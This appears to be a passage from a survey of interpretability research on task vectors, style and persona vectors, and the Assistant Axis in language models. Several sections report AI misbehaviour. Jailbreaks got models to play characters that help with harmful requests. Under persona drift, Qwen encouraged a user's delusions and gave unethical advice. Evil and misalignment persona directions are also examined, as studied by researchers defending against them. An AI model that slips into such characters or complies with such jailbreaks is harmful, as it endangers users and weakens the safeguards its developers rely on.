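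prediction = W x, where W is proportional to Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

If one blended example (x_v, y_v) replaces them all, this becomes

prediction ∝ y_v (x_v · x)

The part in brackets is a single number, so every prediction lies along the direction y_v.

Some tasks run both ways, such as changing "a" to "A" and "A" to "a". For such a pair x and y, W must turn x into y and y into x. Both then lie along y_v, so x = cy for some number c. Applying W twice must return the original vector, which requires c² = 1. The only solutions are y = x, which is copying, and y = −x. Dong and colleagues treat opposites as an example of y = −x, so they expected vectors to work for copying and opposites but fail on other two-way tasks.

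They tested this on Llama-7B, with prompts of ten examples that mixed both directions.

| Two-way task | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower case | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 54% | 35% |
| Present and past tense | 52% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| Copying a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Opposites | 83% | 73% |

The results fit the prediction. When the task had a single direction, the vectors scored 91% on converting lower to upper case and 99% on the reverse. When the directions were mixed, the model still produced the right letter but often in the wrong case.

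The explanation is less convincing than the prediction. If every output lay along one direction, a vector could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" either, yet it scores 91% on that task. The real model must be using information about letters that the simplified one lacks. Another possible explanation is the dummy query. If the prompt ends with "d →", the correct output is a capital, so the vector may encode "make it upper case" rather than "change the case".

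A task vector can work much better than a real example, so describing it as a blended example also needs some care. On grammatical tasks such as forming plurals, Llama-13B scored 56% with one example in the prompt and 85% with a task vector and no examples.

Some one-way tasks are difficult too. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted both kinds of vector from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. The vectors worked for opposites and for finding the negating word in a sentence, where the best accuracy was about 90% for GPT-J and 80% for Qwen. When the task was to mark which part of the sentence the word negates, accuracy was between 0% and 50%. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested only sentences that the models got right with ten examples, so the models could do the task, but the vectors did not reliably make them do it. This may be partly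 because the answers were often several words long.

### Where the vectors form and how long they last

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model forms a task representation during the examples and keeps it active afterward. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and prompts of the form "Q: hot A: cold". They copied the residual stream from different tokens and put each copy at the matching token of a prompt without examples.

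Vectors taken from the colon just before the answer worked well, but those from the "Q", the colon after it, the "A" and the line break had almost no effect on most tasks. A linear classifier applied to any of these tokens could still identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated, with almost perfect accuracy. Its accuracy stayed high among tasks that shared a vocabulary. So most of the prompt carries information that identifies the task, but a vector that can make the model perform the task usually forms only just before the answer.

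This split is not absolute. Copies from the colon after "Q" had some effect when Li and colleagues put them at the colon before the answer. Their methods also moved one vector at one layer, so they would miss a task representation spread over several tokens.

Vectors made from more examples generally worked better, just as ordinary prompting improved with more examples. The exceptions were two tasks that involved counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. With 32 examples, the models counted much more accurately, but the vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not condense into one vector.

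A vector can also cover only part of a task. Some vectors were enough for a longer answer, for instance when the model had to repeat one operation on several words. But when a prompt called for different operations on successive words, such as giving the opposite of the first and doing something else with the second, the vector from the colon supported only the first operation. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas between answers, though replacing the stream at the commas alone did not restore the whole ability. Inserting a vector once therefore does not put the model in a lasting mode. When Todd and colleagues had GPT-J continue ordinary sentences, they added the function vector again at every new token.

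### Steering without a readable answer

A vector that makes the model answer "slow" might add that answer to the residual stream, or it might cause later layers to compute it. One way to investigate is the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the stream at an earlier layer and ranks the resulting words.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared this readout with steering on 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The steering vectors were the average stream with examples minus the average stream without. Nadaf expected cases where the lens showed the answer in an unsteered run but steering failed, and found only 3 among 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 combinations, steering worked but the lens did not show the answer at any layer. For example, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B named capitals with up to 88% accuracy when steered, but the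 right answer was among the lens's top ten words at most 5.6% of the time. A small trained network recovered the answer in five of these ten cases. It had only 60 to 95 word pairs per task for training and testing, so its failure in the other five is weak evidence that the answer was missing.

The gap between steering and readout is probably smaller than it appears from these figures, because the two were scored differently. A steered answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. On the first-letter task, which accounts for three of the ten cases, a model that just repeated the word would have been marked correct. With the vector in place, the lens reading for capitals on Llama still reached only 7.8%. At the last layer, the lens output is the model's own next-token prediction, so many of the correct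 capitals presumably came a few tokens later.

The prompts also named the task, as in "The opposite of {X} is", so the vector was not the model's only information about the task. Nadaf's view that these vectors act as instructions is still reasonable, because the same vector is used for every query and so can't contain the answer to each one. When Nadaf converted the vectors themselves into words, the result was also mostly gibberish.

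### Different heads, equally good vectors

In September 2026, Adler, Byers and Crovella described a way to extract a function vector with less compute (*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*). They measure how much each kind of token attends to every other kind, averaged over a large body of text. From these averages they predict what each head normally adds at a colon. They then run the model on prompts like "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:" and subtract the prediction from what each head actually adds. The heads with the largest differences are those most affected by the examples, and the sum of their differences is the vector. This takes one run per prompt and no shuffled examples.

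Adler and colleagues compared their method of choosing heads with Todd and colleagues' method on Gemma-2-2B. They tested each set of ten heads with both the sum of raw outputs and the sum of differences as the vector. They extracted the vectors from 20 word pairs and tested them on 40 others.

| Task | Todd's heads, raw outputs | Todd's heads, differences | Adler's heads, raw outputs | Adler's heads, differences |
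|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capitals | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Neither method is better overall. For opposites, the two sets had only two of their ten heads in common, and both gave vectors that worked. Finding heads that yield a good vector therefore doesn't establish that the task depends on those heads in particular. The two sets may belong to one process, since Adler's heads were mostly in layers 6 to 9 and Todd's in layers 12 to 15, and the earlier ones could be passing information to the later ones. In GPT-J the methods agreed more closely, with four to seven heads in common and similar accuracy. (Whether steering directions for a character are unique is a separate question, which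 comes up later.)

With the vector for capitals, GPT-2, a much smaller model, named a capital city for all 120 test queries but almost never the right one. The vector made the model answer with a capital but did not make it match each country to its own capital. A test that checked only whether the outputs were capitals would have scored this as a complete success.

### Several tasks at once

The prompts described so far each demonstrated one task, or one task and its reverse. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed examples of several tasks in a single prompt, in random order, with 20 examples of each task. In one prompt, some examples gave the sum of two numbers in digits and others gave it in English, French or Spanish words. The prompt ended with "91 + 83 →", which fits all four tasks. They recorded the probability that GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5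 72B assigned to each task's correct answer.

In all four sets of tasks tested, each model gave appreciable probability to the correct answers of at least two tasks. The probability was split unevenly between tasks, even though each had the same number of examples. Llama, for instance, gave more probability to answers in digits, and Qwen gave more to answers in English. The correct answers for some tasks, such as giving a word's last letter, received very little probability.

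The models might have learned this from mixed lists in their training data. To check, Xiong and colleagues trained a small transformer to return the character at a given position in an eight-character string. Each position was a separate task, and each training prompt demonstrated only one task. When they gave the model a prompt with equal numbers of examples for the second and sixth positions, it assigned a probability of about 0.5 to each of the two correct characters. The probabilities changed with the mix of examples.

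The model samples a single answer, but it computes the probabilities before sampling. To favour both correct answers, the network must have computed at least the beginning of each in the same pass. The tasks may share some of that computation, since all four versions of the sum require the same addition.

This counts against the idea that a context always selects exactly one mapping. The weighted mixture from the Bayesian account of prompting describes these prompts better, with the context setting a weight for each task. A few weights still make a compact key, but they can vary continuously instead of picking out one task. Xiong and colleagues also report that blending the task vectors of two tasks reproduces the effect. Petrov and colleagues' four-task model may have been doing the same thing when, without a prefix, it performed each task about a quarter of the time.

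Dong and colleagues' two-way prompts also contain examples of two tasks, but the query determines which one applies. Llama-7B changed the case of letters perfectly on these prompts. Either the weights depend on the query as well as the context, or the model treats "change the case" as one larger function. If the weights depend on the query, the code that determines the mapping does too, so the code isn't a key, which must be independent of the query.

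### The vectors and the four claims

Every one of these vectors changes what the model does with the same query, so dependence is clear. The evidence for a compact key is strong for simple tasks. GPT-J's vector for opposites came from lists of word pairs, but it also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the opposite of x appeared within five tokens 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it. In Nadaf's tests on the base version of Llama, a vector from one phrasing of the opposites task did as well on other phrasings (74%) as on its own. The evidence does not extend to counting, two-way mappings other than opposites, the scope of a negation or sequences of different operations. A key for those tasks may still exist, spread over several tokens or layers.

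Extracted vectors also give better evidence of selection than trained prompts do, because we can trace where the information came from. Adler and colleagues extracted a vector from 20 pairs of opposites, using heads chosen with the same pairs, and the model then gave the right answer for 76% of other words. The 20 pairs don't specify the opposites of those other words, so that knowledge must have come from the frozen weights, whether some of it was already in the vector or it came in at later layers. Nadaf's results point the same way, since the better a model did on a task without steering, the better steering tended to work on that task.

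What the model stores may be smaller than a whole task. Todd and colleagues took lists of countries and made a vector for "give the capital of the last one" by arithmetic:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

GPT-J was right 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the task. This suggests that choosing an item and converting it are separate operations that a vector can combine. The same arithmetic worked badly for giving the opposite of the last word in a list, where GPT-J was right 7% of the time with the vector and 25% with ten examples.

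There is much less evidence that each task has separate machinery. Todd and colleagues used the same ten heads for every task and chose them by their average effect over all tasks, so heads that serve only one task would tend to be excluded. These heads are better described as shared machinery for identifying the task than as separate machinery for carrying out each one. Yang and colleagues studied the heads that respond to a vector after it is inserted. Removing the most important 10% hurt performance far more than removing a random 10%, but that comparison doesn't show whether it would have hurt another task just as much.

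A suitable test would be a double dissociation that keeps the input words the same and changes only the vector. Given "hot", for example, the model answers "cold" under the vector for opposites and "chaud" under the vector for French. If the two functions have separate parts, some damage should stop the first answer but not the second, and other damage should do the reverse.

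## Directions and learned vectors that correspond to characters and styles

The arithmetic that extracts a task from examples can also extract a tone or style. Researchers average a model's activations over cheerful text and subtract the average over other text. Adding the difference to the model's activations makes its answers more cheerful. Researchers first studied moods and writing styles, then traits such as malice, and by 2026 had mapped hundreds of characters.

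### Style vectors

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, compared two ways of making such a vector for Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. The cheaper way needs no training. They ran the model on labelled texts, such as restaurant reviews marked positive or negative, and computed for each style s:

v_s = average activation on texts in style s − average activation on texts in the other styles

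The vector λv_s was added at layers 18 to 20 while the model wrote its answers, with λ setting the strength. The other method trains a separate vector for each sentence until the frozen model produces that sentence from an empty prompt, then averages and subtracts these vectors in the same way. For the reviews, training took 150 hours and gave only 470 usable vectors per layer. Recording activations took at most 8 hours, covered every review and steered the model more strongly.

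Style vectors clearly affected answers to 49 open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe an artwork, but barely affected answers to 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. When λ was too large, the model produced nonsense, such as describing a character as "sadly sadly sadly".

The vectors also captured more than the styles they were labelled with. When Konen and colleagues steered towards positive sentiment and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the answer focused on a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. Subtracting the average for negative reviews from the average for positive ones should remove what the two sets have in common, but it keeps everything that differs between them, including any difference in topic. Perhaps happy customers write about the food and unhappy ones about the service.

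### Vectors for individual people

A vector can also represent one user instead of a category of style, so that a personal assistant can adapt to that user. *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) turns each user's past writing into a single vector. A small frozen network encodes each past text, and a second, trained network encodes the current request. The system averages the encodings of the past texts, giving more weight to texts that resemble the request. A trained projector then converts the average into a vector that goes before the request. The language model, FlanT5-XXL, stays frozen.

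This method reached 56.5% accuracy in predicting how a user would tag a film, compared with 41.6% for the best method that pasted relevant past texts into the prompt. The two kinds of method did equally well at choosing citations. The vector is not a key in the strict sense, because it changes with the request. But when Liu and colleagues gave every past text equal weight, so that the vector depended only on the user, the system did somewhat worse but still beat the other methods. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) builds a similar prefix from a short written summary of the user's history, to balance the user's habits against explicit requests for a style.

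Some of Liu and colleagues' gain could come from the trained parts learning the task in general. Giving the model another user's vector would show how much of the gain depends on the right user. Cho and Cheong (2026) ran this control on a related system in *Personality Latents*. They gave each person in their training data a vector of 128 numbers, which a trained adapter expanded into a soft prompt of 24 vectors for a frozen Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Training adjusted each vector to make that person's posts more probable, and more probable than they were with someone else's vector. For a new person, a network predicts the vector from their posts, and 60 further training steps refine it.

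Cho and Cheong then asked the model interview questions, such as what it would do on arriving at a party where it knew one person. Scorers trained on human posts estimated the person's Myers-Briggs type from the answers. With the person's own vector, the scorers ranked someone with a given trait above someone without it 78% of the time. The figure was 47%, about chance, with another person's vector and 63% with a reimplementation of Persona-Plug. Results for the Big Five traits, which have better support in psychology, were weak for every method. Cho and Cheong acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect topic or vocabulary.

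At 16 bits per number, the vector holds 2,048 bits, about as much as 256 characters of text. That is enough to describe a person briefly but not to specify how they would answer every question, so most of the rest must come from the model and the adapter, which was trained on thousands of other people's posts. The vector also doesn't seem to just point to something stored in one particular model. Cho and Cheong kept the vectors fixed and trained a new adapter for a Llama model, which still scored 59% with the right person's vector, compared with 49% with the wrong one.

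They also found a direction for each of the four Myers-Briggs traits. These directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.105, and they concluded from this that the traits are stored largely independently. But two random directions in 128 dimensions average about 0.07, so noisy estimates from 120 people would look much the same.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, removed much of the problem with topics by having the model answer the same questions in two opposite ways. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe and reuse the method:

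1. Write pairs of opposite instructions. For "evil", one pair in *Steering at the Source* (2026) tells the model either to show malice or to be ethical and helpful.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both instructions. Twenty questions and five wordings of the instruction give 100 answers for each side.
3. Have a second model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard the failures.
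4. Average the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each side.
5. Subtract one average from the other: v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

One can steer the model by adding a multiple of v to the residual stream, or monitor it by computing the projection h · v/‖v‖, which should rise as the model expresses the trait. Beckmann and Butlin recount that Chen and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Adding a vector brought out the trait, and subtracting it suppressed it. The vectors also predicted how a model's character would shift after narrow fine-tuning, which a later section covers.

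In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests on a pretrained model, adding the evil vector raised the average evil score by 11 points when the text described a character, and by 22 points when it was a dialogue. Without steering, both scores were below 2. The vector therefore works on text unlike the text it came from, as a key should. By the definition used here, though, evil is one trait and a persona is a set of them. (Whether a direction also carries a character's beliefs and actions is a separate question, which comes next.)

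### A map of 275 roles

Unlike a trait, a character such as a librarian has no opposite, so Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, computed an average for each of many characters and compared the averages. With help from Claude, they drew up 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and wrote five instructions for each. Three open models answered the same 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role from each model. One question asked how the role views people who take credit for others' work.

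Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, or only partly while still identifying as an AI. Lu and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately for the two kinds of answer, so the robot role could produce one vector for a full robot and another for an AI with robotic habits. They kept only vectors based on at least ten answers.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The last column of the table gives roughly how many components would be needed if the role vectors varied equally in unrelated directions.

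| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance | If all were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 314 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 324 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 264 |

The roles share most of their dimensions. But the role vectors are averages over many answers, so they don't show how much answers in the same role differ.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lay towards one end, and consultants, evaluators and reviewers towards the other. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each model's role vectors aligned with the component, and the correlation between any two models' measurements was above 0.92. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, and the two models' measurements had a correlation of 0.89. Gemma's second component was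 different, and its third had almost nothing in common with the other two models'.

The set-up may have strengthened the first component. All three models played the same roles from the same instructions. Many roles also contributed two vectors, which differed in whether the model still called itself an AI. That difference alone would increase the distance between the Assistant and the other roles.

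In 18,777 replies from ordinary chat, persona space accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest mostly reflects content and grammar. Some of the variance within persona space may also reflect content rather than character, since a question about statistics might move activations in the same direction as the role of statistician does.

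### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also had the models answer the 240 questions as themselves. Of the first ten components, the default Assistant was extreme only on the first, where it lay 3% of the way in from one end of the range. On the other nine, it lay between 27% and 50% of the way in from the nearer end.

This led them to define the Assistant Axis directly:

axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the fully role-playing vectors

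At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. They recommend this definition for other models, where the first component might be something else.

One test of whether the axis affects behaviour used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally played while still identifying as an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on the role fully. When asked where it came from, Qwen in the role of an economist normally named the company that made it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on both human and nonhuman ones. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, especially in Gemma and Llama.

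Steering towards the Assistant made the models substantially less likely to comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 jailbreaks that asked the model to play someone willing to help with a harmful request. Without steering, these worked 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a character. When steering prevented a harmful answer, the model usually gave harmless advice instead and only sometimes refused.

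The axis thus controls how readily a model leaves its default character, while the prompt still determines which character it takes up. In a further experiment, a model played a role for one turn and then received a harmful request. The model complied more often when its first answer was farther from the Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. However, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the model complied more often after playing the demon.

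### Drift and capping

A model can also move along the axis when nobody asks it to play a role. Lu and colleagues had three other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 on each of four kinds of subject. The tested models stayed near the Assistant when helping with coding and writing. They moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. In one case, a user believed they were awakening the AI, and their family was worried. Qwen told the user that they were "touching the edges of something real".

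Drift along the axis seems to depend mostly on the latest message rather than accumulate over the conversation. A simple statistical model given only the user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. In another conversation, Qwen began as a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

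So the model's position on the axis isn't a key either, because it depends partly on the current query. The measurement also averages over the reply's tokens, so a poetic answer will score as less Assistant-like partly because it is poetic. An experimenter can still use the direction as a key by adding the same amount of it for every query.

Constant steering can damage a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues also tried intervening only when the model moves too far. If the axis v has length 1 and τ is the lowest permitted projection, activation capping changes the stream as follows:

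h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, a projection of 3 rises to 5 and a projection of 7 stays the same. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, roughly the default Assistant's average. They applied the cap at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

Capping cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary of the research. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these tests, so the benefit on new jailbreaks might be smaller. When they replayed the drifting conversations with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions.

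An English threshold may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen in 31 languages. Their English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, although they used only 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so random variation explains little of the gap, though nobody checked the machine translations. In all 30 other languages, even the default Assistant fell below the English threshold, so capping would alter ordinary answers.

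The different directions had similar effects. Across nine languages, steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis led to harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis.

### Whether the directions predate post-training

Lu and colleagues suggest that the main dimensions of persona space already exist before post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained (base) model into an assistant. If so, a prompt or vector that moves a model along these dimensions uses something the network learned in pretraining, which would be evidence for selection.

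They directly compared the base and post-trained models only for Gemma 2 27B. They ran the base model on answers the post-trained model had written for the 275 roles, rather than having the base model play the roles itself, then averaged its activations and repeated the analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model, and the two models' vectors for each role had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

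Part of this similarity could come from the text, since both models processed the same words and a pirate's answers are full of pirate talk whichever model reads them. The result shows that the base model represents the differences between characters when it reads their answers, which it must do to predict what they will say next, but not that it would produce the same arrangement when writing as those characters. The figure of 0.99 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because averaged activations tend to have a large part in common whatever the role. The cosines for the components are more informative, since Lu and colleagues subtracted the overall average before computing them. Anthropic's summary describes extracting "very similar" axes from base models in the plural, but the paper describes this comparison only for Gemma.

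Lu and colleagues took the Assistant axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the base models speak more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. When the opening invited a self-description, the steered models more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful.

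The direction therefore had a related meaning before post-training. But it was extracted from the post-trained models, so this experiment can't show that it was the main difference between characters in the base models, or that one end already corresponded to an AI assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude only that the direction developed from helpful human characters and later acquired other associations, such as being an AI.

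Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for single traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, using text that the base model wrote itself. For the evil vector, the prompt described a character called Alex who meant harm and asked what Alex would do in some situation. Vectors from as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining could steer the finished assistant towards the trait. The evil vector reached full strength early, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

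They conclude that the same direction persists throughout. Yet the earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. As with the different languages, different directions can have similar effects, so successful steering doesn't establish that two directions are the same. In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors from pretraining generally affected the assistant version more than they did in OLMo, but evil vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect. Having a base model write its own answers in all 275 roles would be a fairer test of whether persona space as a whole comes from pretraining.

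### Adjustable knobs or separate entries

Personas seem to be positions along a few shared dimensions rather than separate entries in a list. These dimensions account for most of the differences between hundreds of roles, and vectors can move a model along them by any amount.

Low dimension alone doesn't show whether characters are stored separately or produced by adjusting a few continuous controls. Separately stored characters could also have a simple arrangement, with similar characters close together. Two coordinates locate any town on a map, but the towns are still separate places with details that the coordinates leave out. A point halfway between two characters should produce a coherent blend if the dimensions are continuous controls, whereas the answers should switch from one character to the other if the characters are stored separately.

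The steering results don't yet show whether individual answers change gradually or switch abruptly. Konen and colleagues found that average sentiment changed smoothly with the steering strength λ, and Lu and colleagues found that the share of answers in a new persona changed with steering strength. But an average can change smoothly even if each answer switches abruptly, because different answers can switch at different strengths. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' test on character descriptions, the evil score rose by an average of 11 points with a standard deviation of 26 points, so the vector changed some answers a lot and others very little.

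Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found signs that a model playing a character reuses some of the features in its ordinary answers and adds others. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many learned directions, or features, with only a few active at once. They compared a small Gemma model's ordinary answers with its answers as a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and with stories it wrote about characters. At a middle layer, the ordinary answers shared 44 features with the role-playing but only 7 with the stories. When role-playing, the model kept features associated with the Assistant and added others for its new subject, such as dogs or teaching. Characters in the stories lacked the features that make a model behave like the Assistant, although there were only five such features at that layer.

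This evidence suggests that playing a character changes more than the model's position along a few shared directions, but doesn't completely replace the Assistant. The features for dogs and teaching resemble entries for particular characters, but they represent subjects that many characters could use.

A few dimensions might still be enough to pick out a character. Eight 16-bit numbers hold only 128 bits, too few to describe how a pirate would answer 240 questions. Lu and colleagues steered only along the Assistant Axis and named the role in the prompt. One could instead set Qwen's eight main components to the pirate's values without mentioning pirates in the prompt. If Qwen only became flamboyant, the components would control just a general manner. If it began talking about ships, the eight numbers would have selected the pirate character, and the weights would have supplied the details.

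## Whether a persona direction controls a whole character

When adding a vector makes a model sound malicious or mystical, it is natural to conclude that the vector has switched on a character stored in the network. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Adding the vector makes the model's output resemble the persona's.
2. The model uses the same direction when it takes on the persona by itself, for example in response to a prompt.
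3. The direction moves the persona's traits, beliefs and actions together.

If all three are true, the direction controls the persona. It still doesn't have to select a separate component, just as a calculator's switch between degrees and radians doesn't select one.

### Steering compared with random directions

A large enough push in any direction disturbs a network, so a persona vector has to affect its trait more than other vectors of the same length do. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their persona vectors with two controls at five points in pretraining. The first was a random direction. The second was a vector recomputed from the same answers after flipping each answer's label (shows the trait or doesn't) with probability one half. Both controls had almost no effect on the trait, and the real vectors' effect was 3 to 10 times as large.

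A random direction is a weak control, because in thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost anything the model uses. A vector for an unrelated quality is a stronger control. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports both controls for a direction associated with malicious answers in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Transplanting this direction raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.55% to 3.55%. The share was 0.90% with a random vector and 0.38% with a sentiment vector of the same length. The choice of direction clearly mattered, but more than 96% of the answers were still not misaligned.

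An average effect can also hide failures on individual prompts. A steering vector is the average of the differences between paired contrasting examples, and these differences may point in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that individual differences were about equally long in every dataset, but their averages varied widely in length because some differences cancelled each other out. If three of four equally long differences point one way and the fourth points the opposite way, the average is half as long as each of them, and no single direction fits all the prompts.

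*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between a vector's length, which is the size of the activation difference, and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour. One therefore has to steer with a vector and read the model's answers to find out whether it works.

Standard tests are a poor substitute for reading a steered model's outputs. *Steering at the Source* steered two models towards six personas, including an evil one, a humorous one and a helpless "loser". For five of the six, scores on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than 0.5%, even when the steering was strong enough that the text stopped making sense. Where the steering was applied also made a large difference. Among settings that kept coherence at 80 or more out of 100, the best humour scores for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 17.8 when steering the residual stream after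 the MLP and 60.7 when steering three attention heads. A weak result may therefore come from steering in the wrong place.

### Different directions with similar effects

The second premise assumes that there is one direction to find. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can't single one out. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in activations at some layer into the resulting change in the model's scores for each possible next token. Steering with v changes these scores by about Jv. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

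J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers just as v does. One such v₀ is enough to give infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

Researchers tested whether different vectors could have similar effects on a trait, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a trait's vector changed the text's trait scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The researchers also extracted each trait's vector in two ways, from the contrast between examples and from the direction in which activations varied most. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the trait never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

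These experiments support the theory less than they seem to. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the next-token scores 43.7 from their normal values, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 40.9. The perpendicular vector therefore had a large effect that the formality classifier doesn't measure. J also depends on the prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another.

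The comparison of extraction methods has a different weakness. A direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so adding it could as easily make a text gloomier as happier. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. If adding either one had the same effect on sentiment, that effect may have been small.

Successful steering doesn't establish that an experimenter has found the direction the model itself uses. The better evidence for this general conclusion comes from experiments described earlier. The Assistant axes for different languages pointed in different directions but affected harmful compliance about equally, and two nearly separate sets of attention heads gave good vectors for opposites.

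### What a persona prompt does to the activations

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) also measures a prompt's effect directly. A model first wrote answers under a prompt that asked for some trait. Heyman and Vandeputte then ran the model on the same answers without that prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other, token by token. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector would make the same change at every token. This is expected from the attention formula, because the share of attention that goes to a prefix varies from token to token.

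Heyman and Vandeputte then kept a single direction v but let its strength depend on the token's own activations h_i:

h_i ← h_i + α · max(0, w·h_i + b) · v

They trained w, b and v to imitate the prompt. This method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks, and for personas it compared favourably with prompting. So one direction may capture much of what some persona prompts do, as long as its strength can vary. But they trained some versions only to make the prompted answers more probable, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the internal changes match the prompt's. They also say that a single direction doesn't suit every instruction.

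Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely puts a model in an internal state that no prompt could produce. Prompts are built from a finite vocabulary, so one could list them all, and the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The probability that adding a steering vector to one of these states gives exactly another is zero, just as adding a random real number to a fraction almost never gives another fraction. Even if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

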